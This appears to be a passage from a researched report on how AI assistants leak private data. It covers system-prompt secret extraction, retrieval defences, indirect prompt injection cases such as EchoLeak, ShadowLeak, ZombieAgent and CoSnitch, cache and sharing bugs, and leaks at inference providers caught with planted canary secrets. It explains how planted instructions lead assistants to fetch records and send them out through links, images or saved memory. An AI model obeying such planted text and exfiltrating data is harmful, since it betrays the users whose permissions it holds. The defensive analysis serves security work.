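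These results are best cases because the researchers chose the most revealing tasks for each model. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked no measurable information about secrets of four digits or more. The attack also requires that the attacker know the secret's length and that the system prompt single out the secret for protection.

That last condition suggests a cause. Fairoze and colleagues think that the model reveals the protected value by avoiding it even where it would be harmless. If someone lists "random" digits and never picks a 7, a reader can guess that 7 is the digit being avoided. Consistent with this, they recovered about 5% of the digits from Opus under a one-line confidentiality instruction and 64% under a long policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the opposite on Qwen3-8B, where stronger warnings made the secret harder to detect, though never undetectable. An operator can't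 count on either result when wording a system prompt.

Secrets in ordinary prose are harder to extract than digits. Fairoze and colleagues also tried to infer facts in a user's saved memories, such as a health condition, from routine answers. Their method detected about 64% of the facts that were present, but it also reported a fact in about 32% of cases where it was absent. That is well above chance but too unreliable to act on in any one case.

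In an ordinary chatbot, any secret in the context belongs to the operator or the user. But an assistant that writes to outsiders on a person's behalf may have that person's private details in its context, and an outsider could extract them. Fairoze and colleagues tested such an assistant by planting an instruction to encode the details in harmless-looking text. They recovered a full US Social Security number in about 74% of trials with Opus and 41% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model ever gave the number when asked for it.

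### Defences that work on the text

One defence against collection attacks is a similarity threshold, which drops any passage that scores too low against the question. A question about volcanoes would then retrieve nothing from a staff handbook. But a question that resembles a document passes the threshold, and a skilled attacker can learn to write such questions. When He and colleagues set a threshold so strict that it removed about half of the relevant documents, which would have made answers worse for ordinary users, SECRET still extracted 24.6% of the collection with its first 100 questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems, cite a case in which a threshold reduced copying but cut a score for the quality of ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13.

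An output filter compares the answer with the retrieved passages and blocks or removes anything too similar. Liu and colleagues tested one that removes any run of eight words that also occurs in a protected document. It reduced long verbatim copying to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. Such a filter is more useful for protecting copyrighted text than private facts, since a paraphrase can still reveal a patient's diagnosis. Filters can also miss exact copies if an attacker asks for the text in a disguised spelling and converts it back afterwards.

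Summarising the passages before the model sees them has a similar weakness. In He and colleagues' tests, summarising prevented word-for-word extraction, but the output stayed close in meaning to the original passages. A judging model also preferred the ordinary system's answers about four times out of five. Lyu and colleagues found that summaries barely reduced what their attack obtained.

Screening users' messages works better against open requests for stored text than against disguised ones. In LeakDojo, a model that checks incoming messages cut one attack's leakage from 57.5% to 0.2%, because the message asked so openly for a copy. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the request as a harmless task, leakage went back up to 59.6%. Adding an output filter reduced it to 26.5%, which is still too high for a system that holds medical records. Another detector, tested by He and colleagues, caught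 SECRET on two of four models, but it also flagged 96.1% of a set of complicated but innocent prompts.

Published claims that such defences work deserve some caution. Of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey, 92% report that their method improves protection. Only 11 tested an attacker who could ask repeated questions and learn from the answers, and most used general-knowledge datasets containing few secrets.

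### Filtering by permission before the search

All these defences try to limit what the model does with a document after the search has allowed it in, or they make the document harder to find. Permission filtering removes it from the search. Let D be the whole collection and Dᵤ the passages that user u has permission to read. Instead of

Topₖ(q, D)

the software computes

Topₖ(q, Dᵤ)

for the question q. A forbidden passage isn't among the candidates, so no wording of the question can bring it to the top. The identity comes from the login, as in the clinic's safer lookup. Since the passage never enters the context, it can't influence unrelated answers either. Of the defences compared here, this is the only one that also deals with secrets that leak despite a refusal.

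Many systems search everything first and then remove what the user may not see. If the removal works perfectly, the model gets only permitted text, but the forbidden passages have already left the database, and a fault in the filter could let them reach the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates this approach as insufficient on its own for regulated data. It recommends storing permissions with each passage and applying them during the search, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a physically separate index. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which searching first exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, and another in which enforcing permissions inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

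Because real permissions can be complicated, a developer might let a language model judge who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this and reached 85% accuracy, which means a wrong decision about once in every seven requests. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored higher in the same experiment. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) found a persistent trade-off between leaking data and refusing legitimate requests when models had to enforce roles in database queries.

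*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that checking a user's identity before the search is no longer enough, because permission for a whole document is too coarse. An employee may be allowed to read a project report but not the salaries in its appendix, and once the whole report is in the context, rules do little to control what the model does with it. The objection is fair, but the paper's remedy applies the same principle to smaller pieces of text, by checking permissions again and removing the forbidden details before the model receives them.

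A permission filter also fails when the permissions themselves are wrong. If a folder of contracts is open to the whole company by mistake, the assistant will find them for anyone who asks, with or without a jailbreak. Old copies are another risk. Tran and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's documents, revealed the contents of a confidential file that was supposed to have been deleted. To prevent this, the software has to apply every deletion and permission change to each affected passage in the search index.

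Permission filtering doesn't protect a public chatbot's documents, because all visitors have the same access. A builder can't let the chatbot use a document whenever it answers and also keep that document from a determined visitor. OpenAI's documentation for GPT builders, as quoted by Dark Reading, gives the only dependable advice: "Don't include information you do not want the user to know".

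## Hidden instructions that turn an assistant against its user

Permission filtering keeps a document from people who aren't allowed to read it, but it doesn't stop an attacker from getting the document through the assistant of someone who is. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in an email, web page or file that the victim's assistant will read. If the assistant follows them, it can fetch the document and send it to the attacker. Manipulating a model in this way can therefore expose another person's data.

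The clinic's receptionist, for example, has an assistant that can open every patient's appointments. Suppose it can also read and answer incoming messages. The patient who is curious about a neighbour sends the clinic a question about opening hours and hides instructions for the assistant in the same message. When the receptionist asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the software copies this one into the model's context. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it requests the neighbour's record. The server checks that the login is the receptionist's and correctly returns the record. The model then puts the record into a reply to the patient, who has never used the assistant.

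The patient has influenced the tool request, but the request uses the receptionist's permissions. The assistant is again a confused deputy, though this time the permissions are correct, because the receptionist needs them.

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The person using the chatbot | An outsider, who may not even have an account |
| Whose permissions apply | The attacker's | The victim's |
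| Who is harmed | The operator, or whoever the output is used against | The victim, and anyone whose data the victim can open |
| Where the data goes | To the attacker's own screen | To the victim's screen, unless the attacker has a way to send it elsewhere |

Unlike a jailbreaker, someone who plants instructions must therefore get the data from the victim's assistant to a place the attacker can read, a step called exfiltration.

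### Three conditions for a theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three conditions that together make such a theft possible: the assistant has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can control, and it can communicate with the outside world. Willison attributes the danger to the same property that makes models useful, their ability to follow instructions written in ordinary language. Models follow these instructions wherever they appear in the context, though not every time.

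An assistant that can only read the web can still meet the third condition, because loading a page or picture can also send data out. The software sends the address to the server that holds the page or picture, and the address can include extra text that the server's owner can read in the logs. Willison points out that even a link for the user to click may be enough.

Removing any one of the conditions stops the theft:

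- **No private data.** If the clinic's assistant can't open records while it is reading a patient's message, the hidden instructions may still spoil the summary, but there is no record to send.
- **No untrusted text.** An assistant that reads only the clinic's own handbook gives the patient nowhere to plant instructions. This is hardly practical for an assistant that handles email, since anyone can send one.
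- **No way out.** If the assistant can't send messages or load anything from outside, the neighbour's record might appear in the receptionist's summary, but the patient won't see it.

Willison considers the way out by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making an assistant much less useful.

People can create all three conditions without realising it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to assistants, encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers, and no supplier sees the whole combination. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison describes one for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public reports filed by strangers, open private code and publish changes.

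### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's emails, chats and files to answer employees' questions, so it meets the first two conditions by design. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending one email, an attack they called EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, EchoLeak could take any data from Copilot's context.

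The email supplied the untrusted text, which Copilot could retrieve into its context alongside the company's own documents, as it would any other email. The stolen data was then sent out as part of a web address. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that he had already seen this method in a dozen other products. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

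Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, that it evaded both the classifier Microsoft had built to detect planted instructions and the software that removed suspicious links. The attack succeeded because it combined several bypasses, each for a different defence.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that it could expose internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and adds that customers didn't need to do anything. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. Customers would have had trouble checking this themselves because the attack gave no visible sign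 to users or administrators.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

On 18 September 2025 the security company Radware published a similar attack on Deep Research, an agent within ChatGPT that OpenAI had introduced earlier that year. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) explains that the attack worked when a user had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web. The inbox met two of the conditions, since it held both the victim's private emails and the attacker's planted one, and browsing let the agent send private data to the attacker.

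The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer, so a company monitoring only its own network would have seen nothing unusual. Radware listed personal and health information, business deals, legal strategy and passwords among the data at risk. OpenAI had confirmed and fixed the flaw by the time Radware published it.

OpenAI's fix stopped ShadowLeak by blocking one way of carrying data out through links, but *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that Radware got round it "with modest effort". Radware found another way to carry data out through links and announced the new attack, ZombieAgent, on 8 January 2026. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ZombieAgent could reach Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub as well as Gmail.

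ZombieAgent could also plant instructions in ChatGPT's saved memory, so the attack could continue after the original email was gone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the researcher, Bado, describes using these instructions to leak all of the user's later conversations with ChatGPT. Memory makes it harder to keep the three conditions apart, because an assistant may read the attacker's text when it has no private data to steal and act on it days later, once it has some.

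OpenAI patched ZombieAgent in December 2025, and Particle.news reports that the company restricted which links from emails the agent may open. Probably no one used the attack for real thefts. Radware (2026) announced only that the flaw "could expose enterprises to invisible data theft", and Infosecurity Magazine describes demonstrations. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that thefts had already happened, but it is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents.

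### Copilot and Grok in August 2026

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The attacker put text in a link to the genuine Copilot website. If a logged-in victim clicked the link, the site ran the text as though the victim had typed it. The danger was the same as in an indirect injection, because an outsider wrote the text and the victim's permissions applied, though strictly speaking the attack was not one, since the text did not come from a document the model was reading.

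In tests with a connected Gmail account, the researchers got Copilot to retrieve the full text of emails, including one that contained a password. Copilot sent the data out by opening web pages. The researchers list calendar entries, files in Google Drive, earlier chats and saved memories as other possible targets. They also found a true indirect injection, in which a malicious web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise it. The instructions stayed there until the user deleted them, even if the user changed their password.

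The researchers found part of the flaw by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. Copilot's explanations of its refusals revealed an undocumented feature of the website. Manipulating their own chatbot taught the researchers how the product worked, but they still needed a victim's click to get the victim's emails.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis knows of no real-world abuse of the flaw. It was the third Copilot flaw the company had found that year. The Next Web reported that one of the others, SearchLeak, could expose a business user's emails, calendar entries and files after one click. Also in August, Lahav (2026) showed in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* that a malicious document could give an outsider live control of a victim's Copilot.

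According to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, the attack on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sent out the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier, along with everything the user had typed in the conversation. It did not need a connected inbox, because a conversation can itself be private data. This too was a demonstration by researchers, who told xAI about it on 3 June 2026. However, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported on 20 August that the attack still worked.

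The researchers also tried the technique on Google's Gemini, where it got the model to produce instructions for an incendiary weapon, which safety filters would normally block. But it couldn't steal the user's data, because the tool that runs programs for Gemini had no access to outside websites. The same disguise made theft possible on Grok because the software around that model could send data out.

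### Whether layered defences are enough

All these attacks depend on a model treating someone else's text as an instruction. Willison, like David C, doubts that developers can reliably prevent this. Ars Technica compares the usual guardrails to putting a barrier along a dangerous bend in a road instead of banking the curve. By June 2025, Willison had listed 14 cases of such data theft since April 2023, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data was sent out.

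The argument for layered defences is that no single layer has to be perfect. Suppose that a filter misses 5% of malicious emails, the model obeys 5% of those the filter misses, and a check on outgoing data fails in 5% of the remaining cases. If the failures are independent, the share of emails that succeed is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. That sounds reassuring, but repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds here too, and the failures are unlikely to be independent. An attacker can open an account on the same product and practise until one email gets past all three layers, and that email may then work against many other customers. EchoLeak got past several defences in just this way.

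Even so, vendors have better evidence than they did in 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Willison reports that Anthropic tested how well users screen commands themselves by slipping one clearly dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid developers. Only 13.6% refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. So asking a person to approve each step, which many products treat as a safeguard, seems to give rather weak protection.

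Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate of such attacks would be about 0.4%. But attempts within a scenario probably resemble each other, and counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%.

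An Anthropic engineer suggested that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would love to believe it, but wants more independent confirmation. One of Willison's worries is an attack that looks like normal programming work, such as installing a software package that turns out to be malicious. We can also learn little from the test about office assistants like Copilot, which read email from strangers all day.

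OpenAI has taken a different approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began offering to personal accounts in June 2026. The setting limits the network requests that could carry data out, but OpenAI says planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison approves because ordinary software enforces the limits with fixed rules that no prompt can override. The setting is optional, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said that it "is not meant for everyone". He recommended it for people at higher risk, who may accept losing some features. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

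Rules that limit where an assistant can send data can also have gaps. Claude's tool for opening web pages was supposed to accept only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but Anthropic had made an exception for certain links. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used the exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception. In 2025 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had an expired domain on its list of trusted websites. Researchers registered the domain and used it to receive data about potential customers. These were ordinary mistakes that the companies could correct once someone had found them.

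Microsoft's experience since EchoLeak is the best reason to doubt that layers of defence are enough. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that each began with an email the victim didn't need to open, which Copilot retrieved when the victim asked it for something. Data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file or a program that Copilot ran, even though Microsoft's documentation said such programs couldn't send data out. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers know of no real attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the same team had found EchoLeak, and quotes the team's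 verdict that "too little progress has been made".

Layered defences make these attacks harder, and in some coding agents they may already rarely succeed. But the track record of Copilot and ChatGPT gives little reason to trust a model that reads strangers' text with a way to send out records whose leak would do serious harm. The clinic could use one assistant to summarise patients' messages without access to records, and another to look up records without reading the messages. The two should not share a memory, because instructions planted in the first could then reach the second.

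## Failures that show one user's data to another

Many documented exposures of other people's chats came from faults in the ordinary software around the model. They did not require anyone to make the model follow a stranger's instructions, as researchers had to do to steal emails through Copilot. In one case, a subscriber could see a stranger's payment details just by opening the page for managing a subscription.

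A chatbot service runs many customers' conversations on the same computers. **Isolation** is the separation of one user's or customer's data from another's on such a shared service. Suppose that Anna and Ben both have accounts and that Anna has shared nothing with Ben. Write R(b, a) for everything the service sends to Ben when his own data is b and hers is a. Isolation requires

R(b, a) = R(b, a′)

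for any other data a′ that Anna might have stored. If she had written completely different chats, Ben would receive the same things, apart from the random variation in a model's answers. This is a stronger requirement than keeping Anna's data out of the model's text, because R also covers web pages, emails and downloads. It even covers the speed of an answer, which can depend on what other people have recently asked.

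Isolation between users can fail even when access control works. After correctly checking that Anna is allowed to see her chats, a server can still fetch them and send them to Ben.

Chatbots also have more places where one user's data can leak to another than older web services do. Uzonyi, an independent researcher whom OpenAI rewarded in 2026 for reporting a possible leak, lists the familiar protections of web applications, such as login tokens and database rules about who may read which row. Chatbots add caches that reuse calculations between requests, search indexes that hold many users' files, and a context that combines text from several sources. Uzonyi considers the isolation of users' data in these newer parts less mature. But the best-documented failure at a large chatbot company happened in an older, more ordinary part of the system.

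### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see titles from another person's chat history. The company published an explanation the same week. To avoid checking its database for every request, it kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store. OpenAI's servers communicated with Redis over a shared pool of connections. A server took a connection from the pool, sent a request, collected the answer and put the connection back.

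Each connection behaved like two queues, one of requests and one of answers. The server collected the answer at the front of the queue, which was the right one as long as every earlier request had collected its own. With Anna and Ben as the two users, the fault worked like this:

1. Anna opens ChatGPT, and a server asks Redis for her chat titles.
2. The server cancels the request after sending it but before collecting the answer, perhaps because Anna has closed the page.
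3. Anna's titles arrive anyway and stay in the connection, which goes back to the pool.
4. The server uses the same connection for Ben, collects the answer at the front of the queue and gets Anna's titles.

Usually the mix-up caused an error, and Ben had to try again. But sometimes the leftover data was the same type as the data he had requested, so the server accepted it and Ben's page displayed Anna's titles as his own.

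A cancellation had to come at just the wrong moment to cause this. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI changed its server software in a way that accidentally caused a spike in cancellations. According to the company, this gave each connection a small probability of returning bad data. On a busy service, a small probability is enough. If one request in ten million returned somebody else's data, a service that handled a billion requests a day would make

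10⁹ × 10⁻⁷ = 100

such mistakes daily. (These figures are only an illustration.)

OpenAI thought that, besides the titles, the first message of a new conversation might have appeared in someone else's history if both users were active around the same time. For 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window, another user might also have been able to see their name, email address, payment address, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of their card. Full card numbers were never visible.

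The 1.2% is the share of those subscribers whose details may have been visible, and fewer had their details actually seen. A subscriber could see a stranger's details only by opening the subscription page during those nine hours or by opening a misdirected confirmation email. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data reached someone else was "extremely low". Outsiders can't check that estimate, but the explanation of the bug is easier to check because the faulty code was in redis-py, an open-source library.

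These leaks happened outside the model. The titles appeared in the list beside the conversation, and the payment details appeared in emails and on an account page. Ben could not have chosen to see Anna's data. No prompt would have made her titles more likely to appear, and training the model to refuse more often would not have protected her.

OpenAI sent the maintainers of Redis a patch for the bug. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user requesting it. With that check, the server can discard Anna's titles even if a connection returns them to Ben. OpenAI then searched its logs to confirm that messages were available only to the right users, and improved its logging so it would notice if the fault came back.

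### A shared link that could steal private chats

The Redis fault showed people a stranger's data at random, but a flaw that OpenAI fixed in October 2026 would have let an attacker choose the victim. ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a web page and share the link. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how researchers at the company Parameter built a shared conversation that could read the private chats of a signed-in user who opened it.

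The attack combined two ChatGPT features. The first, Preview, runs small web pages whose code appears in a conversation. Because that code might do anything, ChatGPT runs it inside a closed-off frame with a different web address, and browsers stop code at one address from reading a page at another. The second feature, which draws interactive graphs, loaded the mathematics library MathLive and its on-screen keyboard into the main ChatGPT page.

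The preview couldn't access the main page directly, but browsers let separate frames send each other messages. The receiving program is supposed to check who sent each message, but MathLive didn't do this for messages that changed its keyboard layout. Because a layout could contain web code, the preview could get MathLive to place the attacker's code in the main page. ChatGPT also limited the websites from which the page could load programs, but the researchers found an allowed site that would return code of their choosing.

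After that, the attacker's code ran with the victim's login. In tests it listed the victim's conversations, retrieved text from one that the victim had never shared, and sent the text to an outside server. It could also take actions in the victim's account. The browser was the confused deputy. It was properly signed in, so OpenAI's servers answered its requests with data that the account was allowed to see.

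The researchers' first working version would have required the victim to connect or use an app that the researchers controlled. They then found a way to put the graph and the preview in one public conversation. In the most reliable form of the attack, the victim opened the link and clicked an ordinary Preview button. In a later form, the preview opened by itself, and the researchers reproduced that three times in a separate account.

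A jailbreak would have added little here. The graph and the preview were in the attacker's own conversation, and ChatGPT makes both in normal use. The model did not need access to the victim's chats, because the attacker's code fetched them directly from OpenAI's servers.

According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, and OpenAI raised its rating to critical on 21 October and fixed it on 26 October. The researchers had tested it only on their own accounts, so their tests did no harm, but someone else could have found the flaw earlier. OpenAI paid $5,000 for the report, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, called "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

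### Chats that anyone could open

Shared links can expose chats even when the software has no such flaw. A user who sends a link to one colleague may well think of the conversation as private, but anyone with the link can read it, and a search engine may find it. In *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, Staunstrup (2026) reported in July that people had found thousands of conversations with Claude through Google, some containing medical records or cryptographic keys. The same had already happened with chats from OpenAI, Meta and Grok. Anthropic has since fixed the problem with Claude's chats.

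Chats sent through 302.ai, an aggregator that gives customers access to many companies' AI models, were exposed without users having to share them. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found one of 302.ai's storage areas on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the internet. It held 17.6 million files, of which more than 144,000 (about 0.8%) were AI chat logs containing personal information. The rest included business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) gives a slightly higher total.

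The owner of this kind of cloud storage can require a login or leave the files open to anyone who finds the address. If the files are open, a visitor can download other people's chats without sending a message to a model. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor did so in this case, but proving that no one copied the files would require complete records of every download.

### Two million prompts with fake secrets

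Someone reading prompts on their way to a model is harder to detect than an open folder. Many applications send their users' prompts through a broker such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many inference providers, the companies whose computers run the models. Encryption protects the prompt between these companies, but each of them decrypts it to process it or pass it on.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November for the security company Dragos, reports a large test of this chain. From July to November, HD Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing canaries to widely used AI services. The canaries included passwords, web addresses and access keys for empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). The team used each canary only once,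 in one prompt to one provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If somebody tried a key, Moore could look up which prompt it came from and which provider had received that prompt.

*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports, separately from Dragos's conclusions, that third parties opened the web addresses and used the AWS keys. Nobody could have guessed the keys, so the text of the prompts must have reached someone who should not have had it, or at least a system that acted on it. Who or what received the text, and how, is a matter of interpretation.

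| What Moore's team observed | Dragos's interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody used about 200 AWS keys, all from prompts sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October | Attackers had broken into the provider and were copying its customers' prompts | An employee, or another company that received the provider's traffic, took them |
| People who seemed to be on home internet connections tried to log in to test servers | Resellers were reading prompts in their own logs | Someone had broken into the resellers' computers |
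| A Chinese AI lab's systems opened web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models | The lab did not respect customers' privacy settings | An automatic security scan opened the links, though this could still breach the settings |

The evidence of theft is strongest for the 200 keys. According to Faisal, whoever took them got every request that the team sent during those periods. Someone who copied a random half of the traffic would have had only a 0.5²⁰⁰ chance of getting all 200, which is practically zero. The thief therefore seems to have been copying everything that passed through some part of the provider's system. Someone then tried to use the keys to access several Amazon services, which is hard to explain innocently.

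The leaks were concentrated at one provider, where the rate during those periods was 100%, so the overall figure of 200 in two million doesn't mean that one prompt in 10,000 leaks. The study also can't give an upper limit on how much leaked, because a thief who stored the prompts without using the keys would have gone undetected.

Dragos also found signs of theft at two other providers, and it named none of the three. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. None of the providers knew anything was wrong until the researchers told them in November, which suggests that a provider's assurance that it has seen no breach is weak evidence that none occurred.

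On some marketplaces, individuals resell access to models, and each request goes to whoever offers the lowest price. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, explains that a reseller who switches on request logging can read and keep customers' prompts, with no break-in needed. Dragos has not named the marketplace or said that it belongs to OpenRouter. The people the researchers traced tried logins one at a time, which is consistent with someone reading the logs and trying out what they found.

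### What a no-retention setting can promise

Some of the stolen prompts carried a request for zero data retention, under which a provider does not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes the remark "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". The setting is a promise by the company that receives the request, and it can reduce what an intruder finds in old logs. But the provider still has to read each prompt to answer it, and an intruder can copy the prompt then.

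In the Chinese lab's case, the provider itself may not have kept the promise. Its systems opened the web addresses in about two-thirds of the prompts that the team had marked for no data collection or zero retention. In another case, one of the planted addresses appeared in an internal chat at a Chinese company 24 days after the request, which is hard to explain unless somebody had stored at least part of the prompt.

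A provider might collect data from users' requests without meaning to spy on anyone. The Chinese AI company MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Customers had marked some of these requests for zero retention. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the saved addresses. It found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

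The explanation is plausible, since security software often opens suspicious links to examine them, but it doesn't answer the objection. A private web address can contain a password or lead straight to a document, and a customer who has asked a provider to store nothing would not expect it to log the address and visit it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised people who had used several of them on its platform to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

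In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026), OpenRouter accepted that the findings were serious. It removed three providers from its service and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each one provider's access point for one model. Some of these withdrawals were precautions, so 125 is not the number of endpoints that leaked data. OpenRouter said that the research had shown no breach of its own systems, and that it was adapting the canary method to keep testing providers itself.

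The three companies in the study may not be the three providers that OpenRouter removed. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the ones it removed. Its announcement links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, but OpenRouter doesn't say whether these are the companies it removed or the ones Dragos found. In the title of its notice, Together acknowledges a leak of prompts from June and July. Novita's notice concerns requests to MiniMax.

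Customers can avoid the intermediaries by sending prompts directly to the company that runs the model. Dragos considers this the least exposed option for people who don't run models on their own computers, although its tests also recorded large US providers opening the planted addresses. Moore advises keeping live passwords and keys out of prompts, which works no matter which company in the chain has the problem.

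### A stranger's medical file in ChatGPT

In the 2023 and October 2026 cases, investigators could establish that data had crossed, or could cross, between accounts, because OpenAI had its logs and Parameter controlled both accounts. A report dated July 2026 on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd is much harder to judge. Uzonyi was using ChatGPT normally when it produced what looked like another person's medical file, unrelated to the conversation.

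Uzonyi reported this as a failure to keep users' data separate. The reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for more information and proof of harm. A follow-up insisting that the data was real was marked as a duplicate. After another report, OpenAI did a broader internal review and confirmed an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the issue, gave the report the highest priority rating and paid $2,000.

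The payment does not prove that ChatGPT revealed a real patient's file. In the abstract of the published report, Uzonyi writes that OpenAI later confirmed this. Further down, however, Uzonyi writes that OpenAI did not confirm that the text was another user's real information, or that it contained personal or health data at all. OpenAI's message supports the more cautious version, since the company acknowledged only "unexpected model output" that appeared to contain sensitive information unrelated to the conversation.

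The report's title calls the incident a leak "via Prompt Injection", but Uzonyi explains that the label came from the reporting process, and that nobody planted an instruction or otherwise attacked the model. Someone who counted bug reports by title would therefore list this one as an attack on the model.

OpenAI has not published the cause. Uzonyi offers two hypotheses but has tested neither. The first is that a fault in a cache attached part of one user's context to another user's request, and the model continued the stranger's text as though it belonged to the conversation. This would resemble the 2023 fault, except that the wrong data would have gone to the model instead of a web page. The second is that the search through uploaded files failed to apply the filter that limits it to the user's own files, and so retrieved a stranger's document. Uzonyi thinks this would fit the file-like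 structure of the text.

A software fault could also have led the model to make up the medical record, for instance by giving it an empty or damaged file. OpenAI could then have found and fixed a real problem even though no patient's data had moved between accounts. The high rating and the payment make this less likely, since a company has little reason to pay for a harmless hallucination. A real leak seems somewhat more likely, but the published facts aren't enough to confirm it.

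To see why Uzonyi and the reviewer had so little to go on, it helps to consider how evidence should change the odds of a leak against an invention:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | leak) / P(evidence | invention)

Models can invent realistic records, so the detail in the medical file was about as likely whether the model made the file up or showed another user's data. The detail therefore hardly changes the odds between the two explanations.

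Failing to reproduce the result is no more informative. Suppose that the fault affected one request in 100,000 and that a reviewer made 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing nothing, even though the leak was real, would be

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The reviewer would also almost certainly not have seen the file again if the model had invented it, so the failed attempts to reproduce it were hardly evidence against a leak. Closing the report because of them was still understandable, since a bounty programme can't investigate every odd answer.

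Only OpenAI's own records could have provided better evidence. Uzonyi suspects that the internal review compared the text with those records, but OpenAI has not said so. The published report rightly omits every detail that could identify the patient, so readers cannot check whether such a person exists.

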